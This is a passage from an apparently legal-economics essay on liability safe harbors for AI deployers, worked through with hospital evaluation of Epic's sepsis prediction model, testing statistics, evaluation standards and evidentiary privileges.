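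One advantage of a safe harbor over a mandate is that deployers can decline it. In the invented example, a tool that could do only $200,000 of harm isn't worth testing, because doing nothing costs $40,000 in expected harm and using the checklist brings the total to $42,000. A mandate would force its deployer to test it anyway, while a strict harbor would let the deployer skip testing and remain liable for any harm. In Shavell's model, the outcome depends on how diluted liability is. If liability is very weak, regulation alone does as well as regulation and liability combined. By the same reasoning, a harbor that forgives very weak liability won't produce much testing.

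### Rewarding the effort that courts can see

In the example, the checklist is simply a worse test. In real organizations, the same people often do both the testing and the paperwork, and a court can see the paperwork much more easily than the testing. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of job in 1991, using a model in which a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. A strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other, so a weaker reward, or none, may give a better overall result. The standard illustration is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and drops whatever the test doesn't cover.

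A hospital's AI committee can spend an afternoon completing the risk register or reading through the alarms that nurses ignored. If immunity depends on the register, the committee will work on the register. Legislators can measure diligence better, for example by asking for results broken down by patient group instead of a statement that the hospital considered bias. If the measurement stays poor, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports a smaller reward, perhaps a modest reduction in damages instead of immunity.

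### What happens to the developer's testing

Protecting deployers also affects developers, because deployers are their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents. They can make the chatbot safer with their own private data or pay the supplier for more safety training. Under these assumptions, the supplier invests in safety because its customers want to avoid losses. A safe harbor that removed the agencies' liability would weaken their reason to pay the supplier for a safer chatbot, and nobody else in the model would pay instead.

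The assumption that developers bear no safety costs is extreme, since some face pending lawsuits. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a general rule from the economics of accident law that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party without liability has an incentive to invest too little in preventing it. For the dialysis patients, the hospital can run the local test and the developer can supply better training data, which is a reason to keep some liability on both.

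Weak requirements on deployers might even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models minimum safety rules for a general-purpose developer and for the specialists who adapt its technology. Because the developer moves first, it can leave to the specialists any work the law will force them to do, and a low minimum may not make up for what the developer leaves out. Vendors could respond similarly to a checklist condition for deployers, supplying a ready-made form with the tool and spending less on the tool itself.

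### Using AI more widely

Deployers also decide how much to use AI, which economists call the activity level, and testing doesn't determine that. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) shows that careful drivers drive too much under a negligence rule because they don't pay for the accidents that careful driving still causes. Under strict liability they do pay for those accidents, so they consider them when deciding whether to make a trip.

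A protected deployer is like the careful driver. Suppose that the tool in the invented example would save a hospital $50,000 and have no other benefits, and that exposure is 0.30 under strict liability. Without a harbor, the hospital's cheapest option is the checklist, at $58,000 including expected liability, so it doesn't buy the tool. With the lenient harbor, the hospital's cost falls to $10,000, so it buys the tool. The purchase saves $50,000 but has a total cost of $170,000. A statute could thus increase both the number of evaluations on record and the amount of harm, because more deployers would be using tools that were not worth using.

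The strict harbor has a milder version of the problem. Deployers adopt any tool that saves them more than $60,000, although its total cost with real evaluation is $100,000. Calfee and Craswell mention a possible correction from Shavell's work, illustrated by a railroad whose sparks set fire to fields. If the law can control the railroad's spending on spark prevention but not the number of trains, it can help to require more prevention than would otherwise be efficient, because the extra cost leads the railroad to run fewer trains. By the same logic, the evaluation required for protection should be somewhat more demanding than the risk of a single deployment would justify.

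Society sometimes needs wider use of a technology. If the sepsis alarm saves patients but saves the hospital little money, the hospital will buy too few, and relief from liability may lead it to buy more. Early users also produce information about a technology's risks that others can use for free. These benefits are a good reason to encourage adoption, but not to do so through a weak testing condition. A direct subsidy would also encourage adoption, while leaving the hospital liable for defects it failed to look for.

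## What counts as a reasonable evaluation made in good faith

In the worked example, the checklist caught 20% of defects and real evaluation caught 80%. A statute cannot simply set a required catch rate of 80%, because nobody knows how many defects a test missed until they cause harm. Legislators have to describe the evaluation instead, and a natural description is a reasonable evaluation made in good faith. A deployer acts in good faith if it wants to know whether the tool works and honestly reports what it finds. The evaluation must also be reasonable, meaning that the test had a decent chance of finding the faults that a deployer in that position had reason to look for.

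Reasonableness and good faith are separate requirements, and an evaluation can meet one without the other. Suppose a nurse runs the sepsis alarm over 200 old admissions, finds that it caught every sepsis case, and reports this to the hospital's AI committee. Everyone involved is honest, but the test is too small to be reasonable. If about 3% of admissions involve sepsis, those 200 records contain about six cases, and an alarm that catches all six could still be missing more than a third of all cases. Now suppose the hospital's data team tests the alarm on 20,000 admissions, looks at dialysis patients separately, and finds that it misses cases among them. The executive who signed the contract then removes that page before the committee reads the report. The test was reasonable, but the hospital did not act in good faith.

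An evaluator can also be dishonest by reporting only the most favorable of several respectable analyses. Sepsis, for example, has several official definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one alarm against three of them at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The alarm's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers published all three results. A hospital that ran the same analyses and showed its board only the 0.94 would have misled the board, even though that number was accurate.

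Courts cannot observe motives, so they would have to infer good faith from conduct. Useful evidence includes a test plan dated before the results, a record of every analysis, and proof that the results reached someone who could switch the AI tool off. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) criticizes AI developers for designing evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. A hospital that has already paid for a tool faces the same temptation to seek confirmation.

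For the patient, reasonableness matters more than good faith, because an honest test that could not have found the fault helps her no more than no test at all. A safe harbor that required only good faith would protect the hospital with the 200 records.

### The Epic sepsis model

The standard example of why hospitals should test AI on their own patients is a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, the leading US seller of electronic health record software. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, but an external validation published in 2021 found 0.63. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating health care AI, uses this result to show how a model can look successful when tested on one population and fail on another.

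Later studies found even more variation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the model, from slightly worse than chance at ranking patients to as good as Epic had reported. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three studies and got 0.65. The results vary so widely that a hospital can't infer much about how the model would perform on its own patients from either Epic's figure or the pooled one.

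Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model failed partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor, so to some extent it was detecting that a physician already suspected an infection. In 2022 Epic released a second version that each hospital can train on its own records. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the first version's at all four.

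Local differences remained, though. The alarm produces a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital picks the cut-off that alerts staff. The cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, even though the model's measured performance looked acceptable at both places.

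### Evaluating the sepsis alarm

A competent evaluation starts with a written statement of which patients and wards the alarm is for and what a nurse does when it goes off. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of clinical AI, recommends requiring evidence that the output leads to a clear clinical action and that the local workflow can handle it. Measuring the alarm's accuracy is premature until someone has decided who responds to it, including overnight.

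The test cases should resemble the patients the alarm will be used on, and they must not include cases used to train it. Dutta and colleagues trained their local copy on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 others from March to August 2024. The hospital also has to check which patients the test excludes. Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. Depending on the site, that removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The exclusion is fair for studying the model, but a hospital needs to know that the alarm does nothing for those patients.

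Then the hospital measures sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert, and specificity, the share of other patients who don't. At a cut-off of 9, Dutta and colleagues found a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of about 81% under the definition of sepsis most common in research. Nearly nine in ten alerts were still false, because only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis. In 1,000 encounters, the alarm would catch about 24 of 29 patients with sepsis and also go off for some 187 patients without it.

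Calibration is a separate property: predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk turn out to have sepsis. A score of 60 on Epic's alarm does not mean a 60% risk, and staff who read it that way will make bad decisions even if the alarm ranks patients well.

An average across all patients can hide poor performance in some groups. In the Massachusetts study, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because 68% of encounters were emergency patients who went home, and very few of them had sepsis, which made the ranking task easier. Wong and colleagues checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. These are sensible standard categories, but they wouldn't reveal a problem with dialysis patients. The hospital has to add that group itself, perhaps by asking nurses which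 patients always have strange blood results. Such local knowledge is the main thing a deployer can contribute that a developer can't.

Before anyone relies on the alarm, the hospital should run a silent trial, in which the software scores real patients as they arrive but staff never see the scores. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published guidance, found that many sources recommend one. A silent trial shows what the alarm would have produced at the time, before anyone completed or corrected the record, and whether it would have helped. An alert doesn't help if it arrives after the physician has ordered treatment. Dutta and colleagues stored a score for every patient every 15 minutes. When they kept only the scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test often used when physicians suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from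 0.89 to 0.75.

A silent trial cannot show how staff will react, so the hospital also needs a pilot on a few wards. If nurses act on only half of the correct alerts, an alarm with 82% sensitivity leads to action in 41% of cases. The pilot should measure how often staff dismiss alerts and how long treatment takes to start. Wong and colleagues recommend suppressing repeat alerts, and modeled an eight-hour silence after each alert.

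The hospital should also decide in advance when it will stop using the alarm. It might suspend the alarm if sensitivity falls below 70% in any patient group, or if nurses dismiss 95% of alerts, and it should name the person who can turn it off. People find it much easier to explain away a bad result if they never wrote down what would count as one. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends specifying unacceptable failures before deployment and keeping the ability to suspend the system or return to an earlier version, which is good advice well outside gastroenterology too.

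Monitoring continues after that. Dutta and colleagues recalculated an unchanged model's accuracy every week and found no decline over their study. Updates require more than monitoring, and the gastroenterology review treats each one as a formal change with its own validation criteria and approval. It warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or one group of patients.

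### How many cases are enough

Suppose a test of n independent cases produces no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n.

If a system has zero failures in 300 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. With zero failures in 3,000 cases, it could be as high as about 0.1%. When the failure is a sepsis alarm missing a case, only patients who have sepsis count toward these totals, because the alarm can't miss sepsis in anyone else.

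| Sepsis cases tested, all caught | Miss rate the test cannot rule out | Encounters needed if 2.9% involve sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | about 200 |
| 50 | 6% | about 1,700 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 102,000 |

The cases also have to be independent. Repeat admissions of the same patient don't count as separate cases, and neither do scores taken every 15 minutes, of which the median patient at Michigan had 93. A report based on a million predictions may include only a few hundred people with sepsis.

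Real alarms miss some cases, so the hospital estimates the share they catch, with a margin of error. With 5,832 sepsis cases, the number in the Massachusetts study, a sensitivity of 82% has a margin of about one percentage point. With 102 cases, the margin is about seven points. Suppose that only 20 dialysis patients had sepsis last year and the alarm caught 12. The observed sensitivity is 60%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A sample this small can reveal a large fault, even though it can never show that a tool is safe. Here, even the top of the range is below 82%, which is reason enough to check dialysis patients manually.

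The same formula gives the chance that a test would have found a problem. If a tool fails 1% of the time, a test of 50 cases has a 39% chance of including at least one failure, and a test of 300 cases has a 95% chance. This is about as close as we can get to defining reasonableness numerically, but it doesn't determine which failure rate the hospital should have worried about. That depends on how bad the failure is.

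### What the hospital cannot see

A deployer cannot find some faults however hard it tries, because it usually cannot inspect the training data. Under federal certification rules, developers of health record software have had to give customers a "model card" for predictive tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) lists the contents, which include the intended patients, known risks, the nature of the training data and the process for external validation. A card that mentioned only large city hospitals would have given the sepsis hospital a reason to check its dialysis patients. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping the model-card requirement.

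The hospital also cannot see inside the model. It can find that dialysis patients get misleading scores without learning why, so it cannot predict which other patients will have the same problem. It cannot rule out rare failures either, because ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. Only the developer, or many hospitals pooling their records, could assemble that many.

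Developers can also change the software without telling anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A hospital could easily adopt the same practice by stating that its evaluation covers version 2, adult patients and a cut-off of 9. It could also rerun a fixed set of old cases every week, since different scores for the same records would show that the software had changed.

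### General-purpose models and agents

The sepsis alarm produces one number, and the hospital eventually learns whether the patient had sepsis. Much of the AI that hospitals now use is harder to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use of generative AI was writing notes from recorded conversations with patients. Hospitals with any AI reported an average of about nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey.

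One evaluation cannot cover nine uses, because a model that writes good visit notes may write bad discharge summaries. To check a summary, a clinician has to compare it with the record, since a reader can't tell from the summary alone that an allergy was left out. The model can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a single good answer is weak evidence that it is reliable.

Agents, which take actions in sequence instead of only producing text, add two difficulties. Errors accumulate, so if each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step task succeeds only 82% of the time. And an agent can do whatever its access permissions allow, including things nobody thought to test. *The VIBE-HI framework*, an article on AI-written software in health care, describes two products from early 2026. Oracle Health's agent can create orders autonomously. Epic's Agent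 Factory lets any staff member configure an agent without writing code, so there may be agents that an AI committee doesn't know about and can't evaluate. A reasonable evaluation of an agent has to cover how well it does its task and also which records and functions it can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and whether its actions are logged. The same article cites a survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days.

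### Process standards and performance standards

Legislators who don't want to describe all this themselves can refer to an existing standard. Most of these are process standards, which set out how an organization should manage risk, rather than performance standards, which set the result a system has to achieve.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, and leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, including policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. Outside auditors can certify that an organization meets them. Both documents call for testing, but neither sets anything like a minimum sensitivity for a sepsis alarm, so a hospital could follow either one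 conscientiously and still run an alarm that misses too many sepsis cases among its dialysis patients.

A newer process standard is aimed at hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. The certification covers governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and staff training.

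Process standards apply to thousands of different tools, don't go out of date with each release, and cover things that accuracy figures don't measure, such as whether a nurse's complaint reaches anyone. But a performance standard is harder to satisfy with paperwork. Legislators could require, for example, that a sepsis alarm catch 80% of cases in every large patient group, with no more than ten alerts for each true case.

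But the hospital could then look for the most flattering way to count. In Massachusetts, the choice of sepsis definition alone moved the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The unit of counting matters even more for false alarms. Wong and colleagues found that 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, but only 2% to 4% of the 15-minute scores above the cut-off were followed by sepsis within four hours. No legislature will manage to fix the definition, the unit and the exclusions by statute for sepsis alarms, and then do the same for résumé screeners and loan models.

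A standard for the evaluation itself seems more practical. It would require results on local data, the number of relevant cases, results by patient group with reasons for choosing those groups, limits set in advance, and the version tested. The deployer would choose the numbers and have to defend them. These requirements go beyond those of a management framework, and beyond what many legislators have required when they tied legal protection to one.

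### The federal duty to make reasonable efforts

Hospitals already have one federal duty that depends on reasonableness. Under section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), part of the rules against discrimination in health care, they have "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify patient care decision support tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each such tool, the hospital must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The Code still contained this wording in February 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the rule also applies to other health care providers and to health insurers, and separately prohibits them from discriminating through such tools.

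Epic's second sepsis model uses age and diagnoses as inputs, so a hospital that runs it probably has to identify it under this rule. Kidney failure probably counts as a disability, and if it does, the hospital also has to address the sepsis cases the model misses among dialysis patients.

However, the rule does little to define reasonable evaluation, and it contains no reference to testing. A hospital might comply by keeping a list of its tools and writing to their developers. Because the rule addresses discrimination, an alarm that works badly for everyone does not violate it. The duty to identify and mitigate does not cover a tool that has no protected trait among its inputs, even if lab values act as a proxy for one, though the general prohibition on discrimination still applies. Compliance also does not protect the hospital from an injury suit.

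### What hospitals do in practice

The main evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey, analyzed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, Health Affairs, 2025). About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their health records software vendor. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to test. Hospitals using models to predict inpatient risk were also more likely to report local evaluation than those using them for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for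 accuracy, bias*.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compared those answers with the following year's and separately counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models.

| Type of evaluation | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
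| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after deployment | not in survey | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Testing became more thorough in a year when no broad safe harbor rewarded it. The association asks each hospital's chief executive to have the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, fill in the survey. More worryingly, 15% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 still said they did not know whether they checked them for accuracy. Only about 3% said they checked none.

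*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports from the 2024 answers that about 47% of hospitals with predictive models tested most or all of them for accuracy and bias and also monitored them, while 33% did none of the three for most of their models. Hospitals that did all three were less likely to be using generative AI (40%) than those that did just one (61%), and more likely to be planning to use it in the next year. Careful testing may slow adoption, although hospitals that did none of the three were the slowest to adopt it.

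Only about half of hospitals responded, and their answers are self-reported. The questions set no minimum for what counts as an evaluation, so the nurse's 200 records and the 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts would both qualify. The true rate of competent evaluation is surely lower than these percentages, perhaps much lower. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without any internal validation. Outside health care, Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organizations, and only 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they were running.

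### Hard cases

A hospital that finds the dialysis fault may still be right to deploy the alarm, since an alarm that catches 60% of sepsis in dialysis patients could be better than relying on busy nurses alone. It could also be worse than no alarm if nurses watch patients less closely when it doesn't go off. The hospital should therefore compare results with and without the alarm, warn the staff, give dialysis patients a manual check and set a date to review the decision. If it does none of this, it is using the alarm carelessly despite having evaluated it reasonably, and a safe harbor whose conditions cover only the evaluation would still protect it.

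A hospital that tested version 1 of Epic's model and now runs version 2 has evaluated a different product. The cut-offs do not carry over, so the old results are not a safe lower limit, even though version 2 is better. The studies that Patel and colleagues pooled used cut-offs of 5, 6 and 8 for the first version, whereas the second needed cut-offs of 14 to 37 to catch 60% of cases. A hospital that kept its old setting could overwhelm its nurses with alerts. If it knew about the upgrade, relying on the old test was unreasonable. If the developer made the change without notice, whether that reliance was reasonable depends on whether the hospital had asked for notice in its contract and was monitoring the scores. Keeping the old version is also common. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still running version 1, years after outside studies had shown its weaknesses.

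Repeating the developer's benchmark is not a reasonable evaluation, because it cannot find local faults. Suppose that a hospital runs version 1 on Epic's own test data and gets the same figures that Epic did. This confirms that the software is correctly installed, which is worth knowing, but the hospital learns nothing about how the alarm performs on its own patients, however many benchmark cases it adds. The hospital may still have acted in good faith, since it may sincerely believe that it has tested the alarm.

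Small clinics are a harder case because they see few patients with sepsis. The Massachusetts study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly serve rural areas. Together they saw 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, and at that rate one of them would need nearly three years to collect 300. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends evaluation in proportion to risk. In explaining section 92.210, the Department of Health and Human Services listed an organization's size and resources among the factors it might consider. Asking less of a small clinic is fair to it, but its patients are as sick as anyone else's. A clinic that can't afford a study can still pool results with similar clinics, check the alarm on the few sepsis cases it has, and keep its existing screening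 so that no patient depends on the alarm alone. If it can do none of these, the reasonable course is to wait to use the alarm until a similar clinic has published results.

Finally, suppose a hospital tests an agent that drafts visit notes and finds the drafts good. Months later the agent orders a drug that a patient had only mentioned in conversation, and the patient has a bad reaction. The hospital's evaluation of the notes, however thorough, has no bearing on the order. Whether the hospital acted reasonably depends on why the agent could place orders. If the hospital had blocked that function and tested the block, and a later update silently removed it, the evaluation was probably reasonable. If the function came switched on and nobody checked, the hospital left the agent's most dangerous ability untested.

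## When test results become evidence against the tester

When a hospital evaluates its sepsis alarm carefully, the records help it prove its good faith. But if the results were bad, the same records help a patient's lawyers even more, and a hospital that expects this may prefer not to evaluate the alarm.

### How a finding turns into liability

Suppose the hospital's data team finds in March that the alarm catches only 60% of sepsis cases among dialysis patients, and emails the result to the AI committee. The committee keeps the alarm and tells nurses to check dialysis patients by hand, but the nurses skip the check on busy nights. In November a dialysis patient loses her leg to sepsis that nobody noticed, and she sues.

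During discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's relevant documents, her lawyers ask for every evaluation of the alarm and receive the March email. The email proves that the hospital knew of the fault, so the lawyers only have to argue that it did too little afterward.

The email may also support the more serious claim of recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it. In many states, a jury that finds recklessness can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the plaintiff's compensation. Some states forbid insurance against them.

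In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, Ford's own crash tests became evidence against it. The tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision at moderate speed. A 13-year-old passenger was severely burned in such a collision, and in 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, relying on evidence that managers knew about the test results and about cheap fixes. Few people would want a court to ignore such evidence, but Ford would have had a better defense against punitive damages if it had never run the tests.

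In an invented example, the dialysis fault causes $1,000,000 of harm a year, and a $50,000 manual check would prevent 70% of it. If the hospital never looks for the fault, patients recover 10% of their losses, or $100,000. If it looks and adds the check, $300,000 of harm remains, but the record helps patients recover 40% of that. The hospital then pays $120,000 in damages plus $50,000 for the check. Looking costs the hospital $70,000 more than not looking, though it spares patients $700,000 of harm. If the record did not raise the recovery rate above 10%, the hospital would pay only $80,000 and have a good reason to look.

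A hospital has to decide whether to test a model before it knows the result, and a good result would help it in court. Hospitals also tested more of their models in 2024 than in 2023, although the records gained no new protection. So fear of lawsuits doesn't stop all testing. It seems more likely to affect which patient groups a hospital examines and how much it writes down.

### What a hospital should have known

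Ignorance is not a complete defense to negligence, because courts also ask what a reasonable hospital would have known. But the patient has to prove that a reasonable hospital would have tested the alarm on dialysis patients, which is difficult if most hospitals don't. She also has to prove that the test would have revealed the fault, and her experts may need to run the developer's software on the hospital's old records to show this. A lawyer might pay for that work in a case about a lost leg, but probably wouldn't in a case about a week of extra treatment. The March email would have given her the same proof at almost no cost.

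Under the separate doctrine of willful blindness, a court treats someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The US Supreme Court set out these requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying.

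A hospital that cancels its dialysis analysis after nurses complain about missed cases might meet that test, but one that never thought about dialysis patients, or had a vague worry and no budget, would not. The doctrine therefore does little about ordinary lack of curiosity, which is probably the more common problem. It might even lead a cautious administrator to discourage nurses from putting complaints in writing.

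### Duties that begin with discovery

Some statutes require a company to act once it discovers a problem. Colorado's 2024 AI statute, for example, gave deployers 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that a system had discriminated, and the RISE Act gives developers 30 days to update their documentation. Under such a rule, a deployer has nothing to report unless it discovers a fault, but once it discovers one, it faces an official inquiry and possibly bad publicity, as well as any lawsuits.

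But the fault still endangers other people. If one hospital learns that the alarm misses sepsis in dialysis patients, every other hospital using it needs to know. Dropping the duty might lead to more testing, but the results would reach fewer of the people who could act on them.

Legislators can keep a duty to report dangers while reducing the incentive to avoid finding them. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, companies have 24 hours to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulations treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had exercised reasonable care. This reduces the incentive not to test but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to prove what a careful company would have found. A duty to test at fixed intervals would reduce it further, since it applies whether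 or not the deployer suspects anything.

### Keeping the record out of court

If the record deters testing, the obvious remedy is to keep it away from plaintiffs. Some courts have done this through the self-critical analysis privilege, which protects an organization's candid review of its own conduct. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington, D.C. refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death.

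Most federal courts have since been reluctant to apply it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee. A federal appeals court ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to review safety, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits. Pre-deployment testing of a sepsis alarm looks much more like routine safety review than like an inquiry into a death. *Encouraging Regulated Entities to Comply with Federal Environmental Mandates* (Knight, 2012) discusses the limits of this and other court-made privileges and argues for a federal statute to protect environmental audits.

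#### Hospitals' safety reports

Congress has given hospitals a privilege of this kind. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that studies errors across many providers. With narrow exceptions, plaintiffs cannot obtain these analyses or use them in court, though they can still obtain the patient's medical record.

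An evaluation of the sepsis alarm that the hospital prepared for such an organization would probably qualify. It might lose protection if the hospital made it to satisfy a legal requirement, because the Department of Health and Human Services took the position in 2016 that the Act does not cover records that providers keep to meet outside obligations. The privilege also doesn't depend on the hospital fixing anything. But the Act does get findings to people outside the hospital, who may notice that several hospitals have the same problem.

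#### Lenders' self-tests

The privilege for lenders is more demanding. Congress created it for voluntary tests of compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) added it to Regulation B, the rules under that statute, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers. Section 1002.15, which appears with official commentary in the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, bars regulators and credit applicants from obtaining or using the results of a qualifying test to prove an ECOA violation.

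If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take action reasonably likely to remedy its cause and effect. That might mean changing a lending policy, or offering credit to an applicant whom the test identified as a victim and paying her losses. A judge can inspect the results privately, so the lender's own view that no correction is necessary isn't final. The lender must disclose when and how it tested if someone asks. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them to defend itself. Once a court has found a violation, the results can also help determine the penalty.

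These conditions are sensible, but the privilege fits AI badly. It covers only tests that create new information, such as those that use pairs of fictitious applicants who differ by race. According to the CFPB's commentary, a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify. Yet the natural way to check a credit model is to run it on last year's applications and compare the results by group. A lender could instead run thousands of fictitious applications through the model, but if the model doesn't use race as an input, two applicants who differ only in race will get the same result, even if the model penalizes majority-Black neighborhoods. The privilege also doesn't apply in suits brought only under state law.

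The privilege is still in force, but an April 2026 rule changed the law around it. *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, a note by the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, explains that the rule removed one phrase about prospective applicants from the section on the privilege. It also removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which probably matters more. A lender has to take corrective action only when it finds a likely violation, so a lender that has no intent to discriminate, but whose test shows that its model rejects Black applicants more often, may now be able to claim the privilege and leave the model unchanged.

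That could change again, because the amended rules are being challenged in court. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the rules took effect on July 21 and that briefs in one challenge are due through January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed another challenge on October 29.

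### What secrecy did to cybersecurity investigations

Companies that can't rely on a special privilege often use attorney-client privilege, or the related protection for documents they prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both can cover a technical consultant's work if the consultant is helping a lawyer. Workday has kept its bias-testing data from plaintiffs this way. Companies have used the technique for much longer in cybersecurity, with discouraging results.

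For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about what companies do after a cyberattack. Lawyers often run the whole response. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Courts that decide whether a forensic report is privileged consider who hired the investigators, who paid them and who saw their work. A widely shared report looks like an ordinary business document, so lawyers have a reason to keep it from the engineers who could use it.

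Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers frequently tell investigators of cyberattacks not to recommend security improvements, and restrict their contact with the client's staff. Some lawyers insist on hiring a firm that knows little about the client's network. Lawyers increasingly ask for no final report. They also routinely refuse to give insurers, regulators and the police anything in writing, so other companies learn less from the attack. One investigator described working under a real estate attorney who knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

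The interviews show how lawyers work but can't show how many later attacks their practices caused. They also mostly concern investigations after an attack, when a lawsuit is much more likely than during routine testing. Even so, a hospital that ran its sepsis evaluation through its lawyers and followed the same advice would keep the dialysis result from the nurses on the dialysis ward.

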